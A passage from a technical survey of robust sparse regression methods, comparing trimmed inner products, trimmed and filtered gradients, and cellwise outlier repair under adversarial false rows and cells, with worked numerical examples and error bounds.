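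The argument also covers false cells spread over different rows, because it requires only a limit on the number of false products for each feature. A product is false only if the feature value or the response in that row is false. If each feature column has at most $n_1/2$ false cells, and so does the response, then no feature has more than $n_1$ false products, even if every row contains a false cell.

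### What the guarantee means for one table

Chen and colleagues ran their simulation with $n=1{,}600$ honest rows, $p=4{,}000$ features, $k=10$ nonzero coefficients of 1 or -1, and noise with a standard deviation of 2. For these numbers the expression above is

$$\frac{1600}{8.29\times\sqrt{10\times1.4}}\approx 52 .$$

The unknown constant could make the guaranteed number much smaller. If one of the ten coefficients were 0.3 instead of 1, the 52 would fall to about 16.

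Chen and colleagues prove that an attacker can defeat exhaustive search with $3n/(k+1)$ false rows, which would be about 436 for this table. The claim that the trimmed ranking tolerates more false rows than exhaustive search is therefore about growth rates, since $1/\sqrt k$ shrinks more slowly than $1/k$. Taken at face value, with 4,000 features and noise as strong as the signal, the expression for the trimmed ranking overtakes the one for exhaustive search only when the support reaches about 1,240 features.

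The guarantee for coefficient error is weaker than the one for selection. The bound is of order

$$\sqrt{k\left(\lVert\beta^*\rVert_2^2+\sigma^2\right)}\;\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log p}{n}}+\frac{n_1}{n}\log p\right).$$

For a fixed share of false rows, the second term does not shrink as the table grows. The bound also stays above zero when there is no noise and no attack, because the other true features still disturb each score.

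### The simulation

The simulation compared robust matching pursuit with LASSO and with the error-term method that is equivalent to Huber loss. Chen and colleagues gave the other two methods the penalty weights that minimised their coefficient error, which requires knowing the true coefficients. Robust matching pursuit still found more of the true features and had smaller coefficient errors, especially with many false rows. Beyond about 4% false rows, the other two methods returned coefficients close to zero.

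The attack was designed to mislead methods that fit a model. In each false row, the ten true features are three standard deviations from zero, and the response is the value the true coefficients would predict if their signs were reversed. The irrelevant features are scaled so that a decoy model using only these features also predicts the response exactly.

Trimming removes nearly all the harmful products from these false rows, because they are much larger than typical honest products. The ten contributions to the response are each 3 or -3, so a true feature's product in a false row is either zero or at least 18 in absolute value. An honest product has a standard deviation of about 3.9.

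An attacker who knew about the trimming would choose values that give smaller products. Suppose the attacker adds 64 rows, or 4% of the number of honest rows, each with a response of about 3.2. In these rows, a true feature with a coefficient of 1 has a value of about -3, and an irrelevant feature has a value of about 2.8. The false products, about -9.5 and 8.9, are just small enough that the method keeps them and drops 64 genuine products for each feature instead. On average, the true feature's score falls from 1 to about 0.2 and the irrelevant feature's score rises from 0 to about 0.36, so the irrelevant feature ranks higher. The false responses are within one standard deviation of the mean, so a check on the responses alone would not find them.

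### Real data and the problem of correlation

Jagielski and colleagues wrote their own version of the method and tested it against their strongest attacks on the drug-dose, loan and house-price data. They let it select between one and nine features and used the best result. Its performance varied widely, and in the worst case its prediction error was 63,087 times that of the undefended model.

They blame the assumptions that features are sub-Gaussian and uncorrelated, which real data do not meet. The second assumption is more likely to be the cause, because they had scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1, and features with a limited range are sub-Gaussian. Their data contained many correlated features, including groups of 0-or-1 columns that encoded a single category. They equalised the variances of the features using trimmed products, but correcting for correlations would have required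 a robust way to invert a matrix, which they left out of their study.

Correlation between features can make the ranking wrong even without an attack. Suppose every pair of features has a correlation of 0.4, and seven of the ten true coefficients are 1 and the other three are -1. The coefficients add up to 4, so an irrelevant feature has an average product of $0.4\times4=1.6$ with the response. For a true feature with a coefficient of -1, the average is $-1+0.4\times5=1.0$. Every irrelevant feature therefore ranks above the three true features with negative coefficients.

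Correlation between features can harm predictions even more, because the method uses each score directly as a coefficient. If it selects nine nearly identical features, and the response equals one of them, each gets a coefficient of about 1. The prediction is about nine times the response, and the squared error is about 64 times the variance of the response. Refitting the model on the selected features would avoid this error.

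Trimming can also hide the effect of rare categories. At 20% contamination, these tests had about 117 false rows and 467 clean ones, so the method would drop 117 products for each feature. If a 0-or-1 feature equals 1 in fewer than 117 rows, trimming removes every nonzero product, and the feature's score is zero however strongly it affects the response.

### Trimming the products between features

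LASSO can take correlations into account because it also uses the products of features with one another. Apart from a constant, half its sum of squared residuals is

$$\tfrac12\,\beta^\top X^\top X\beta-\beta^\top X^\top y ,$$

so the data enter only through the inner products in $X^\top X$ and $X^\top y$. Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption*, replace these with trimmed ones. They do the same for the Dantzig selector, a related method for sparse regression. With the false row (20,-20) in the five-point example, trimming one product from each sum gives $6/6=1$, the correct slope.

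Liu, Lin and Yang (2015), in *Robust Elastic Net Regression*, build a family of methods on this idea. Write $\hat\Gamma$ for the trimmed version of $X^\top X$ and $\hat\gamma$ for the trimmed version of $X^\top y$, both scaled so that independent features give a $\hat\Gamma$ close to the identity matrix $I$. The robust elastic net solves

$$\min_{\lVert\beta\rVert_1\le R}\;\tfrac12\,\beta^\top\big(\alpha\hat\Gamma+(1-\alpha)I\big)\beta-\hat\gamma^\top\beta .$$

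With $\alpha=1$, the method is the robust LASSO. With $\alpha=0$, it ignores correlations and shrinks the trimmed scores towards zero, so it ranks the features exactly as robust matching pursuit does. With values in between, it treats the correlations as weaker than they are in the trimmed data.

Trimming can make the problem nonconvex, because each entry of $\hat\Gamma$ may leave out different rows. Take two rows with feature values (3,1) and (1,3), and drop one product from each sum. For both features, the squares are 9 and 1, so 1 remains. The products of the two features are 3 and 3, so 3 remains. The result is

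$$\hat\Gamma=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which no real data could produce without trimming, since it would mean that the features have a correlation of 3. With coefficients $(t,-t)$, the quadratic term is $-2t^2$, which falls without limit as $t$ grows. The constraint $\lVert\beta\rVert_1\le R$ prevents such runaway solutions. Liu, Lin and Yang solve the problem by gradient steps, moving the coefficients back within the constraint after each one, and prove that this ends close to the best solution.

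Handling correlated features reduces the number of false rows the method is guaranteed to tolerate. An error in any entry of $\hat\Gamma$ affects the fit, and the tolerated number is of order $n/(k\log p)$, compared with $n/(\sqrt k\log p)$ for the ranking. The theorem sets $R$ to the sum of the absolute true coefficients, which the analyst would rarely know. For $\alpha$ below 1, it also requires that each feature be correlated with only a limited number of others.

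Liu, Lin and Yang tested the robust elastic net on tables of the same size as in the 2013 simulation, with false rows of the same design. With independent features, $\alpha=0$ did best and $\alpha=1$ worst. They report perfect support recovery with fewer than 800 false rows alongside the 1,600 honest ones, whereas the robust LASSO began to miss features at about 500. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.4, $\alpha=1$ did best. Recovery was perfect with up to 90 false rows, but by 400 nearly all the selected features were wrong. The false rows again produced conspicuous products, so these tests do not show how the method would perform under an attack on the trimming.

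The robust elastic net's coefficient errors were large even when it found the right features. Liu, Lin and Yang therefore refit the coefficients of the selected features $S$ by solving $\hat\Gamma_{SS}\beta_S=\hat\gamma_S$. This inverts a small trimmed matrix, much like the correction that Jagielski and colleagues left out. Refitting greatly reduced the error when the features were independent, but helped less, and less reliably, when they were correlated. It also cannot correct the selection if the wrong features were chosen.

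Trimmed products are also useful when the goal is to estimate the correlations themselves. *Robust Online Covariance and Sparse Precision Estimation Under Arbitrary Data Corruption* (2023) updates trimmed estimates as new data arrive and uses them to estimate a sparse inverse covariance matrix. For normally distributed data, a zero in that matrix means that two variables are independent given the others, so false data could suggest a link that doesn't exist or hide one that does.

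### Trimming again after every step

A later method handles correlated features without trimming the whole matrix. Liu, Li and Caramanis (2019), in *High Dimensional Robust M-Estimation*, improve the coefficients step by step and trim afresh each time. For coefficients $\beta$, row $i$ contributes the gradient

$$\big(x_i^\top\beta-y_i\big)\,x_i .$$

For each feature, the method drops a fixed share of the largest and smallest gradient values and averages the rest. It then takes a step against the averaged gradient, keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients, sets the others to zero, and repeats.

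At $\beta=0$ the gradients are the negated products of features and responses, so the first step resembles robust matching pursuit. Later steps replace the response with the residual. As the model improves, the residuals of the uncorrupted samples shrink towards the noise level, so a corrupted product has to be smaller to avoid being trimmed.

This method finds the correct slope in the five-point example, where the false row (2,-1.9) gave the trimmed inner product the wrong sign. At a slope of $b$, the honest rows have gradients $4(b-1)$, $b-1$, 0 and $b-1$, and the false row has gradient $4b+3.8$. If $b$ starts at 0, the false gradient is the largest at every step, so dropping one value at each end always removes it, and the slope rises to 1.

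Liu, Li and Caramanis prove that the coefficient error is at most of order

$$\rho^2\sigma\left(\varepsilon\sqrt k\,\log(np)+\sqrt{\frac{k\log p}{n}}\right),$$

where $n$ is now the total number of rows, $\varepsilon$ is the contamination fraction and $\rho$ measures how unevenly the features vary in different directions. For uncorrelated features with equal variances, $\rho$ is 1, and strong correlations make it larger. Unlike the bound for robust matching pursuit, this one does not depend on the size of the true coefficients and becomes zero when there is no noise. If every nonzero coefficient is larger than a constant times the bound, the $k$ largest estimates identify the support exactly.

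The table compares the three guarantees for 1,600 rows, 4,000 features and $k=10$. The last column leaves out the unknown constants, so it shows only rough orders of magnitude. It assumes uncorrelated features, and for the ranking it uses the noise level of the 2013 simulation.

| Method | Guarantee covers correlated features | Tolerated share of false rows, order | False rows in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
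| Robust matching pursuit | no | $1/(\sqrt k\,\log p)$ | 52 |
| Robust LASSO | yes | $1/(k\log p)$ | 19 |
| Trimmed gradients | yes | $1/(\rho^2\sqrt k\,\log(np))$ | 32 |

With $\rho=2$, the figure for trimmed gradients falls from 32 to 8. In the theorem, the method also keeps $4\rho^2k$ coefficients at each step, or 160 for a support of ten. The proof uses a fresh part of the data for each step, but Liu, Li and Caramanis believe this is needed only for the proof, and their experiments reuse all the rows.

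In a simulation with correlated features and 10% false rows, the coefficient error fell steadily from step to step, then levelled off at a value that depended on the noise. Without noise, the method recovered the true coefficients to machine precision. The results support the claim that the method can handle correlated features, but they measure coefficient error, not how often the method selected the right features.

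Wu, Liang and Shi (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Sparse Regression with Missing Covariates*, apply the same kind of trimming to data that several institutions hold separately. Each institution computes an average gradient on its own rows and sends it to a trusted coordinator, and some may send arbitrary values. For each feature, the coordinator drops the $b$ largest and $b$ smallest of the $m$ reports and averages the rest. The attacker can then move the average by at most

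$$\frac{3b}{m-2b}$$

times the largest gap between an honest report and the honest average. With 20 reports and $b=2$, this factor is 0.375. Honest reports based on many rows lie close together, so a false report has to be close to them to do any harm. The guarantee allows correlated features and missing feature values, but the coordinator's own data must be clean and fewer than half of the reports may be false. A hospital with a few poisoned rows counts as one false report, so an attacker who can poison a few rows at most of the hospitals is outside the guarantee.

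## Filtering gradients to withstand a constant fraction of false rows

Trimmed gradients treat each feature separately, so the share of false rows they tolerate shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt k$, where $k$ is the number of relevant features. An attacker can shift the average gradient slightly in every relevant feature without using extreme values, and the small shifts add up. Robust gradient methods use combinations of features instead, and the share of false rows they tolerate does not fall as $k$ grows.

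### How hard each row pulls

A row's gradient, which is its predicted minus its actual response times its feature values, pulls the coefficients in the opposite direction, towards values that fit that row better. At the least-squares fit, the gradients of all the rows add up to zero. This balance exposes the false row (20,-20) in the five-point example, where the fitted slope is -0.97:

| Row | Residual (absolute) | Gradient |
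|---|---|---|
| (-2, -2) | 3.94 | -7.88 |
| (-1, -1) | 1.97 | -1.97 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.97 | -1.97 |
| (20, -20) | 0.59 | 11.82 |

Trimming by residuals misses the false row because its residual is small. But the row has the largest gradient, since its gradient alone must offset those of the three honest rows. Dropping the row and refitting gives the correct slope of 1.

With many features, the size of a gradient is a poorer guide. Suppose there are 900 honest rows, 100 false ones and 100 features. The honest gradients scatter around their average with variance 1 in every direction, so a typical one lies about 10 away from it. The attacker places every false gradient exactly 10 away, all in the same direction. Judged by distance, the false rows look ordinary. But they shift the overall average by 1, and they raise the variance along their common direction to

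$$0.9\times(1+1^2)+0.1\times 9^2=9.9 .$$

Among the honest rows, chance alone would raise the largest variance in any direction to only about 1.8, so the kind of filter that Pensia and colleagues apply to features also works on gradients. If the filter scores each row by its squared distance from the average along the suspicious direction and removes rows with probability proportional to their scores, the false rows account for 8,100 of the total score of 9,900. The first row removed therefore has an 82% chance of being false.

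The attacker can't avoid this trade-off. To shift the average by $\delta$, a share $\varepsilon$ of false rows must lie $\delta/\varepsilon$ from the honest average, which adds at least $(1-\varepsilon)\delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance. If the filter stops once no direction has a variance above $V$, the remaining shift is at most

$$\delta\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon V}{1-\varepsilon}} .$$

This is why many error bounds contain $\sqrt\varepsilon$. An analyst who knows how much the honest gradients should vary can get a tighter bound by testing for a small excess over that amount. If the permitted excess is of order $\varepsilon$, so is the shift.

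### Two ways to use the filter

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, observe that gradient descent needs only the mean of the honest gradients at each step, which any robust mean estimator can approximate. Their estimator discards gross outliers and then divides the directions into a high-variance half and a low-variance half. It uses the ordinary average in the low-variance half, where false rows cannot have moved the average far, and repeats the procedure on the other half until one direction is left.

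In Prasad and colleagues' main test, 10% of the rows were false, with a response of 0 and feature values $p$ times as spread out as those of the honest rows, where $p$ is the number of features. Such rows drag the coefficients towards zero, where they fit perfectly, so TORRENT tends to keep them. The errors of TORRENT, Huber regression and RANSAC grew with the number of features, while the new method's error stayed near 0.1. Discarding rows with extreme feature values would also have stopped this attack. More usefully for defenders, fitting the model for several assumed fractions of false rows and choosing among the fits by pairwise comparison on held-out data worked about as well as knowing the true fraction.

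*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) filters less often. It fits the model with any standard learner, finds the direction in which the gradients at that fit vary most, removes rows with high scores along that direction, and refits. Its error is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and does not grow with the number of features. For linear regression, though, the theorem requires the number of rows to grow with the fifth power of the number of features.

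The researchers tested Sever with ridge regression on drug-discovery data with 3,084 training rows and 410 features. The attack added nearly identical rows whose products of features and response cancelled those of the honest rows, which drives every ridge coefficient to zero. With 10% false rows, Sever had a test error of 1.42, compared with 1.23 on clean data and 1.51 to 2.33 for the alternatives. Most of the alternatives, which included discarding rows with large residuals, did worse than no defence because they mainly removed honest rows. Sever's error also stayed fairly low when the researchers tuned the attack against Sever itself, which the tests of TRIM did not do. But they gave Sever the true contamination fraction and chose the ridge penalty on clean data.

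Filtering may need to be repeated. In a spam-filtering test with 3% false emails, six of 48 attacks survived two rounds, because some false emails had a gradient of zero until the filter had removed others. A third round reduced the error from as much as 13.5% to at most 7.4%.

### Searching only sparse directions

These filters need more rows than features. With 1,000 rows and 10,000 features, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about 17, which would hide the suspicious variance of 9.9 in the earlier example. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression*, by Liu Liu, Yanyao Shen, Tianyang Li and Constantine Caramanis, solves this problem by examining only directions that involve few features. The method uses the same main loop as trimmed gradients, keeping the $k'$ largest coefficients after each step, and changes only the robust estimate of the average gradient.

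The average honest gradient is $\Sigma(\beta-\beta^*)$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the features are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the average is $\beta-\beta^*$, which has at most $\tilde k=k'+k$ nonzero entries. A false shift in any other direction does little harm, because the method keeps only the largest entries of its estimate.

Checking every sparse direction separately is impossible. There are about $3\times10^{29}$ ways to choose 10 features out of 4,000. The filter therefore solves an easier convex problem, where $\hat C$ is the covariance matrix of the gradients:

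$$\max_H\;\mathrm{tr}(\hat C H)\quad\text{subject to}\quad H\succeq0,\;\;\mathrm{tr}(H)=1,\;\;\sum_{i,j}|H_{ij}|\le\tilde k .$$

Any direction $v$ of length 1 with $\tilde k$ nonzero entries gives an allowed matrix $H=vv^\top$, for which the objective is the variance along $v$. The maximum is therefore at least as large as the variance in every such sparse direction. If the maximum is below a threshold, the filter accepts the current average. Otherwise, it uses the best $H$ to score the rows, removes one at random with probability proportional to its score, and solves the problem again. Each removal takes out a false row with a probability of at least 3/4. With high probability, the filter stops after removing fewer than 1.5 times the number of false rows. To set the threshold, the analyst has to know roughly how large the noise and the current coefficient error are.

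The errors do not build up from step to step. Suppose a step leaves at most half of the previous coefficient error plus 0.1. The bound on an initial error of 10 then falls to 5.1, 2.65 and 1.43, and levels off at 0.2. The added term comes from noise in the responses, so without noise the method recovers the coefficients exactly, even with a constant share of false rows.

The guarantees assume that the honest features and the noise are normally distributed. Up to logarithmic factors, Liu, Shen and colleagues prove a coefficient error of order

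- $\sigma\varepsilon$ if the features are uncorrelated with known variance, using about $k^2\log p/\varepsilon^2$ rows per step;
- $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ if the covariance is unknown but sparse, so that each row of $\Sigma$ has at most $r$ nonzero entries, using about $r^2k^2\log p/\varepsilon$ rows per step.

At $\sigma=1$ and 1% contamination, these errors are 0.01 and 0.1 before constants. Achieving the smaller error requires a slower algorithm, which adjusts weights on the rows and subtracts the covariance that honest gradients should have. The analyst can subtract it only if they know the covariance of the features. The slower algorithm came from earlier work whose proof contained a false step, and Liu, Shen and colleagues supply a valid argument. The theorems cover a "small constant" share of false rows but give no value for the constant.

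### What the simulations tested

The regression experiments used 500 features, five of which had true coefficients of 1 or -1. Each false row had feature values of 1 or -1 and a response equal to the negative of what the true coefficients would predict, so no single value looked extreme.

A calculation for very large samples shows why the filter works on this attack. With 10% false rows and a noise variance of 0.1, the honest gradients initially average $-\beta^*$ and the false ones $\beta^*$. The variance along $\beta^*$ is 11.7, compared with 10.1 for honest rows alone, so the false rows are hard to detect. But the overall average is $-0.8\beta^*$, so even an unfiltered step moves the estimate to $0.8\beta^*$. An unfiltered method would stay there, because the honest and false gradients now cancel. The variance of the honest gradients has fallen to 0.5, while the total variance is 4.8,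 so the false rows now stand out. The next row that the filter removes is false with a probability of about 87%.

In the experiments, the coefficient error fell at a steady rate and then levelled off. Without noise, it reached machine precision. The results were nearly the same when neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.37. These results support the theory of coefficient error but provide little evidence about feature selection under attack, because the attack shrinks all five relevant coefficients equally. With enough rows, even the unfiltered fit of $0.8\beta^*$ therefore has the right support. The experiments also did not compare the method with any others.

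### From a small error to the right features

With these error bounds, dropping small estimates can guarantee support recovery. If $\lVert\hat\beta-\beta^*\rVert_2\le\delta$, each estimate is within $\delta$ of its true coefficient. Dropping every estimate of absolute value at most $\delta$ therefore recovers the support exactly, as long as every nonzero true coefficient exceeds $2\delta$ in absolute value.

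The bounds of Liu, Shen and colleagues contain an unknown constant, $C$. With $\sigma=1$ and 1% false rows, the relevant coefficients must exceed about $0.02C$ if the features are uncorrelated and $0.2C$ if the covariance is unknown. The final cut is necessary because the method may keep many more than $k$ coefficients. If the most variable combination of features has three times the variance of the least variable one, the theorem sets $k'=9k$, or 90 coefficients when $k=10$. The analyst needs a value of $\delta$ to choose the cut, but can't calculate one from a formula with an unknown constant.

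An attacker who wants to change the selection has good reason to concentrate the error $\delta$ on one coefficient rather than spread it over many. Every method also has some limit on how small a coefficient it can detect. For example, with a single standard normal feature and noise with a standard deviation of 1, changing the true coefficient from 0 to 0.03 alters the distribution of the rows by only about $0.03/\pi$, or 1%. An attacker who controls 1% of the rows can hide this difference, so no method can tell whether the feature matters.

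### Why efficient methods need about $k^2$ rows

With unlimited computing time, about $k\log p/\varepsilon^2$ rows are enough for an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon$. Maximising regression depth, a measure of how well a fit is surrounded by data, is one way to achieve the best rate, but Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) note that it is computationally intractable. The efficient filters need a number of rows proportional to $k^2$.

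The extra factor comes from the convex problem. With $n$ rows, each entry of the gradients' covariance matrix has a sampling error of order $\sqrt{\log p/n}$. The absolute values of the entries of $H$ can sum to $\tilde k$, so these errors can add up to order $\tilde k\sqrt{\log p/n}$. To keep this total small, $n$ must be well above $\tilde k^2\log p$. An exhaustive search over truly sparse directions would have a sampling error of order only $\sqrt{\tilde k\log p/n}$. For $\tilde k=100$ and 4,000 features, that expression is about 0.72 with 1,600 rows, while the convex problem needs 160,000 rows for the same value.

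Evidence suggests that no fast algorithm can manage with far fewer than $k^2$ rows. Liu and Novikov (2024), in *Robust Sparse Regression with Non-Isotropic Designs*, cite a reduction from planted clique, the problem of finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. A fast algorithm for robust sparse regression that needed far fewer than $k^2$ rows would also solve a version of planted clique that researchers believe is hard. They also prove a lower bound for statistical-query algorithms, which use the data only through approximate averages of functions of a single row. With fewer than about $k^{1.99}$ rows, such an algorithm needs more than polynomially many queries to get the error below a small constant, even if the features are uncorrelated and normal. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart (2018), in *Efficient Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Robust Linear Regression*,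 remark that all the recent algorithms for robust high-dimensional estimation are of this type.

So the gap is probably real when the contamination fraction is large. The query bound assumes a fraction of at least order $1/\sqrt{\log p}$, which is 0.35 for 4,000 features, ignoring an unknown constant factor. The gap must close when the fraction is small enough, because trimmed gradients need only about $k\log p$ rows if the fraction is at most of order $1/\sqrt k$, up to a logarithm. The query bound doesn't cover the fractions in between, where many realistic attacks would fall.

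### Heavy tails and correlated features

Real features often have heavy tails, meaning that they take extreme values more frequently than a normal distribution predicts. For such data without an attacker, Liu, Li and Caramanis replace the trimmed gradient with a median of means, which averages the gradients within groups of rows and takes a median of the group averages. This nearly matches the accuracy possible with features without heavy tails, and when there is no noise it recovers the coefficients exactly from about $k\log p$ rows, where LASSO fails.

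Liu and Novikov handle heavy tails and joint corruption together. Their method follows the same steps as that of Sasai and Fujisawa, except in how it clips. Clipping a relevant feature breaks the link between that row's features and its response, so the number of rows needed by an earlier method of Sasai's grew with the size of the true coefficients. Liu and Novikov set the clipping threshold high enough that this happens in at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the rows, and they count those rows as false too. Their method therefore has to withstand twice as many false rows, but the number of rows it needs no longer depends on the coefficients. It also allows 99% of the noise values to be arbitrarily large, provided the noise is unrelated to the features.

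They also drop the requirement that the covariance be sparse. A second algorithm limits the fourth powers of the features along sparse directions, which gives a smaller error but needs far more rows. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The examples use $k=10$, $\sigma=1$, 1% false rows and, where needed, $r=3$.

| Method | Honest features | Rows, order | Example | Error, order | Example |
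|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search | uncorrelated, normal | $k/\varepsilon^2$ | 100,000 | $\sigma\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Liu, Shen and colleagues, row weights | uncorrelated, normal | $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ | 1,000,000 | $\sigma\varepsilon$ | 0.01 |
| Liu, Shen and colleagues, filter | normal, unknown sparse covariance | $r^2k^2/\varepsilon$ | 90,000 | $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.1 |
| Liu and Novikov, first algorithm | heavy-tailed, unknown covariance | $k^2/\varepsilon$ | 10,000 | $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.1 |
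| Liu and Novikov, second algorithm | limited fourth and eighth moments, unknown covariance | $k^4/\varepsilon^3$ | 10,000,000,000 | $\sigma\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.03 |

The jump to $k^4$ also seems hard to avoid. Liu and Novikov prove that with fewer than about $k^{3.99}$ rows and an unknown covariance, statistical-query algorithms cannot efficiently achieve an error well below $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Diakonikolas, Kong and Stewart had found the same barrier in regression without sparsity, at about $p^2$ rows. But for uncorrelated features, Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi describe a 2024 result by Diakonikolas and others that achieves an error of order $\varepsilon$ in polynomial time with about $k^2\log p/\varepsilon^2$ rows, provided the true coefficients are bounded.

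All the guarantees in the table assume that no combination of features has a variance close to zero compared with the others. The ratio of the largest such variance to the smallest is the condition number $\kappa$. If every pair among 4,000 features has a correlation of 0.4, $\kappa$ is about 2,700, so the theorems guarantee little for such data.

Adil, Błasiok and colleagues (2026), in *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples*, examine the role of $\kappa$ for normal features without sparsity. When a combination of features hardly varies, the gradient from honest rows for its coefficient can be as small as $1/\kappa$ of the remaining error. False rows can shift the gradient by about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ times that error. A basic robust gradient method therefore needs $\varepsilon$ to be below order $1/\kappa^2$, or 1% for $\kappa=10$. Their algorithm needs $\varepsilon$ to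 be only below order $1/\kappa$, or 10%, and achieves a prediction error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\varepsilon\kappa}$. For fixed $\varepsilon$ and $\kappa$, its running time is nearly proportional to the size of the table.

It needs about $p/\varepsilon^4$ rows, which grows only linearly with the number of features but rapidly as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. For 100 features and 1% false rows, that is ten billion rows before constant factors. Adil and colleagues also give evidence that the condition on $\varepsilon\kappa$ is more than a weakness of current proofs. When $\varepsilon\kappa$ is large, efficient algorithms may need about $\min(p\varepsilon^2\kappa^2,\,p^2\varepsilon^2)$ rows to do much better than setting every coefficient to zero.

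### Exact selection in 2026

Exact selection also fails when features are nearly identical. *Sparse Regression Distilled from a Single Robust Fit* (2026) tests D-MM, a method that derives a sparse model from one robust regression, on features that include measures of valence and thermal conductivity. The test raised the responses of 5% or 10% of the training rows by eight median absolute deviations and left the features unchanged. D-MM found exactly the right groups of related features in every run, while LASSO did so in 80% of runs at 10% contamination. But D-MM never recovered the exact set of individual features, even on clean data. Two of the valence measures had a correlation of 0.995. For two such features of equal variance, $\kappa$ is about 390, so the condition of Adil and colleagues would allow only about 0.26% false rows, ignoring constant factors.

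Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi also describe a 2026 method by Maurya and colleagues that directly addresses support recovery under joint corruption. It alternates between solving two convex problems, and the paper gives necessary conditions for recovering the exact support. The coefficient error is of order $\sqrt{k\varepsilon}$, which is 0.32 for ten relevant features and 1% false rows. If the cut at $\delta$ used this bound, the relevant coefficients would have to exceed 0.63, again ignoring constants.

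## False cells scattered over many rows

Trimming and filtering both discard whole rows, so they need most rows to be clean. Scattered false cells can leave very few clean rows. If each cell is false with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, a row with $p$ features contains at least one false cell with probability

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^p .$$

If 1% of cells are false, about 40% of rows contain at least one false cell when the table has 50 features, and 63% do when it has 100. Hubert, Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2026) calculate in *Cellwise Outliers*, a review of the field, that 97% of rows are affected when 5% of cells are false and there are 70 features. A method that dropped every affected row would then discard nearly the whole table, although 95% of its cells are correct.

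An attacker can corrupt the same number of rows with fewer false cells than random placement would need, because randomly placed cells sometimes land in the same row. In a table of 1,000 rows and 100 features, an attacker who puts 500 false cells (0.5% of all cells) in separate rows corrupts half of the rows. Random placement at the same rate corrupts about 39%.

The choice of columns matters even more. A false cell in a feature with a coefficient of zero doesn't change the row's residual. If only five of the 100 features are relevant, falsifying 1% of the cells at random spoils about 5% of the rows for a model that uses only those five, and sparse LTS can drop that many. But an attacker can put all 500 false cells in the five relevant columns, 100 in each. Half of the rows then have a false value in a relevant column, and sparse LTS usually drops only a quarter.

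Methods designed for false rows also give some protection against false cells. Each false cell spoils at most one row, so with $p$ features, a method that tolerates a share $\varepsilon$ of false rows also tolerates a share $\varepsilon/p$ of false cells. *On Robust Mean Estimation under Coordinate-level Corruption* (2020) uses this argument for estimating means. With 100 features and a tolerance of 10% of rows, the argument covers only 0.1% of cells. Trimmed inner products do better because their guarantee limits the false cells in each column, not the number of affected rows.

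### One changed cell per row

Hubert and colleagues give a limit for every regression method with two common properties. Adding a linear combination of the features to the response must change the coefficients by exactly that combination, and multiplying the response by a constant must multiply the coefficients by the same constant. Least squares and LTS have both properties. An attacker can make the coefficients of any such method arbitrarily large by changing about $1/(p+1)$ of the cells in each column for $p$ features, or about 1% for 100 features.

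The attack changes one cell per row so that the row fits false coefficients exactly. Suppose the true coefficients are (1, 1), and a row has feature values 1 and 2 and a response of 3. To make it fit the coefficients (10, -10), the attacker can change the first feature to 2.3, the second to 0.7 or the response to -10. By alternating between the three columns, the attacker can make every row fit exactly while changing only a third of each column, and the false feature values need not be extreme.

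Penalised methods such as sparse LTS escape this limit. The coefficients of sparse LTS stay bounded even if every feature value is false, as long as enough responses are uncorrupted. But bounded coefficients are little evidence that a method selects the right features.

### Predicting a cell from correlated columns

The alternative is to repair individual cells and keep the rest of the row. *Detecting deviating data cells* (2016) introduced a widely used method, DetectDeviatingCells (DDC):

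1. For each column, fit robust one-feature regressions on the columns correlated with it.
2. Combine their predictions into one predicted value for each cell.
3. Flag a cell if the gap between its actual and predicted values is unusually large.
4. Replace the flagged cells with their predicted values.

The analyst then fits a regression to the repaired table. Hubert and colleagues use a dataset of 297 cars as an example. It lists one car as reaching 60 mph in 0 seconds, an error that is obvious from that column alone. The width of a Fiat 500 Abarth looks wrong only alongside the car's other measurements. DDC flags both values.

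Suppose two features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and a row has a false 2 in one and an honest -1 in the other. The honest value gives a prediction of -0.9 for the false cell. Honest cells scatter around their predictions with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the false cell is 6.7 standard deviations off. With a correlation of 0.2, it would be only 2.2 standard deviations off, below a common cutoff of 2.58. DDC therefore has little advantage over checking each column separately when the features are weakly correlated.

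When two cells in a row conflict, their columns alone can't show which cell is false. Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023) point out in *Challenges of cellwise outliers* that further correlated columns may identify it. For complicated cases, they recommend cellHandler, from *Handling cellwise outliers by sparse regression and robust covariance* (2019). It considers all the columns together and looks for a few cells that could be changed to make the row ordinary. But it needs a robust estimate of the covariance matrix, and more rows than features.

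*Least trimmed squares regression with missing values and cellwise outliers* (2026) presents cellLTS, which repairs cells and has a proven breakdown point. It alternates between flagging feature cells and re-estimating the covariance matrix, replaces the flagged cells, and then runs LTS with a small ridge penalty. If the method keeps at least $h$ cells in each column and $h$ rows in the final fit, its breakdown point is $(n-h+1)/n$ for false rows and for false cells in each column. With 1,000 rows and $h=750$, an attacker who changes 250 cells in every column cannot make the coefficients arbitrarily large. The theorem requires $h$ to be at least about $(n+p+1)/2$ and the honest feature values to have no exact linear coincidences.

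This is far better than the 1% limit for ordinary methods, but cellLTS does not select features. According to Hubert and colleagues, most covariance estimators of the kind it uses are practical only up to about 20 columns.

### Fitting one feature at a time

DDC repairs the table before the regression begins, without regard to which cells will matter to the fit. *The shooting S-estimator for robust regression* (2015) proposes assessing cells during the fit. For each feature in turn, the method subtracts the estimated contributions of all the other features from the response. It then fits the remainder on that feature with an S-estimator, a robust regression that chooses the line whose residuals have the smallest robust measure of spread. It repeats the cycle until the coefficients settle.

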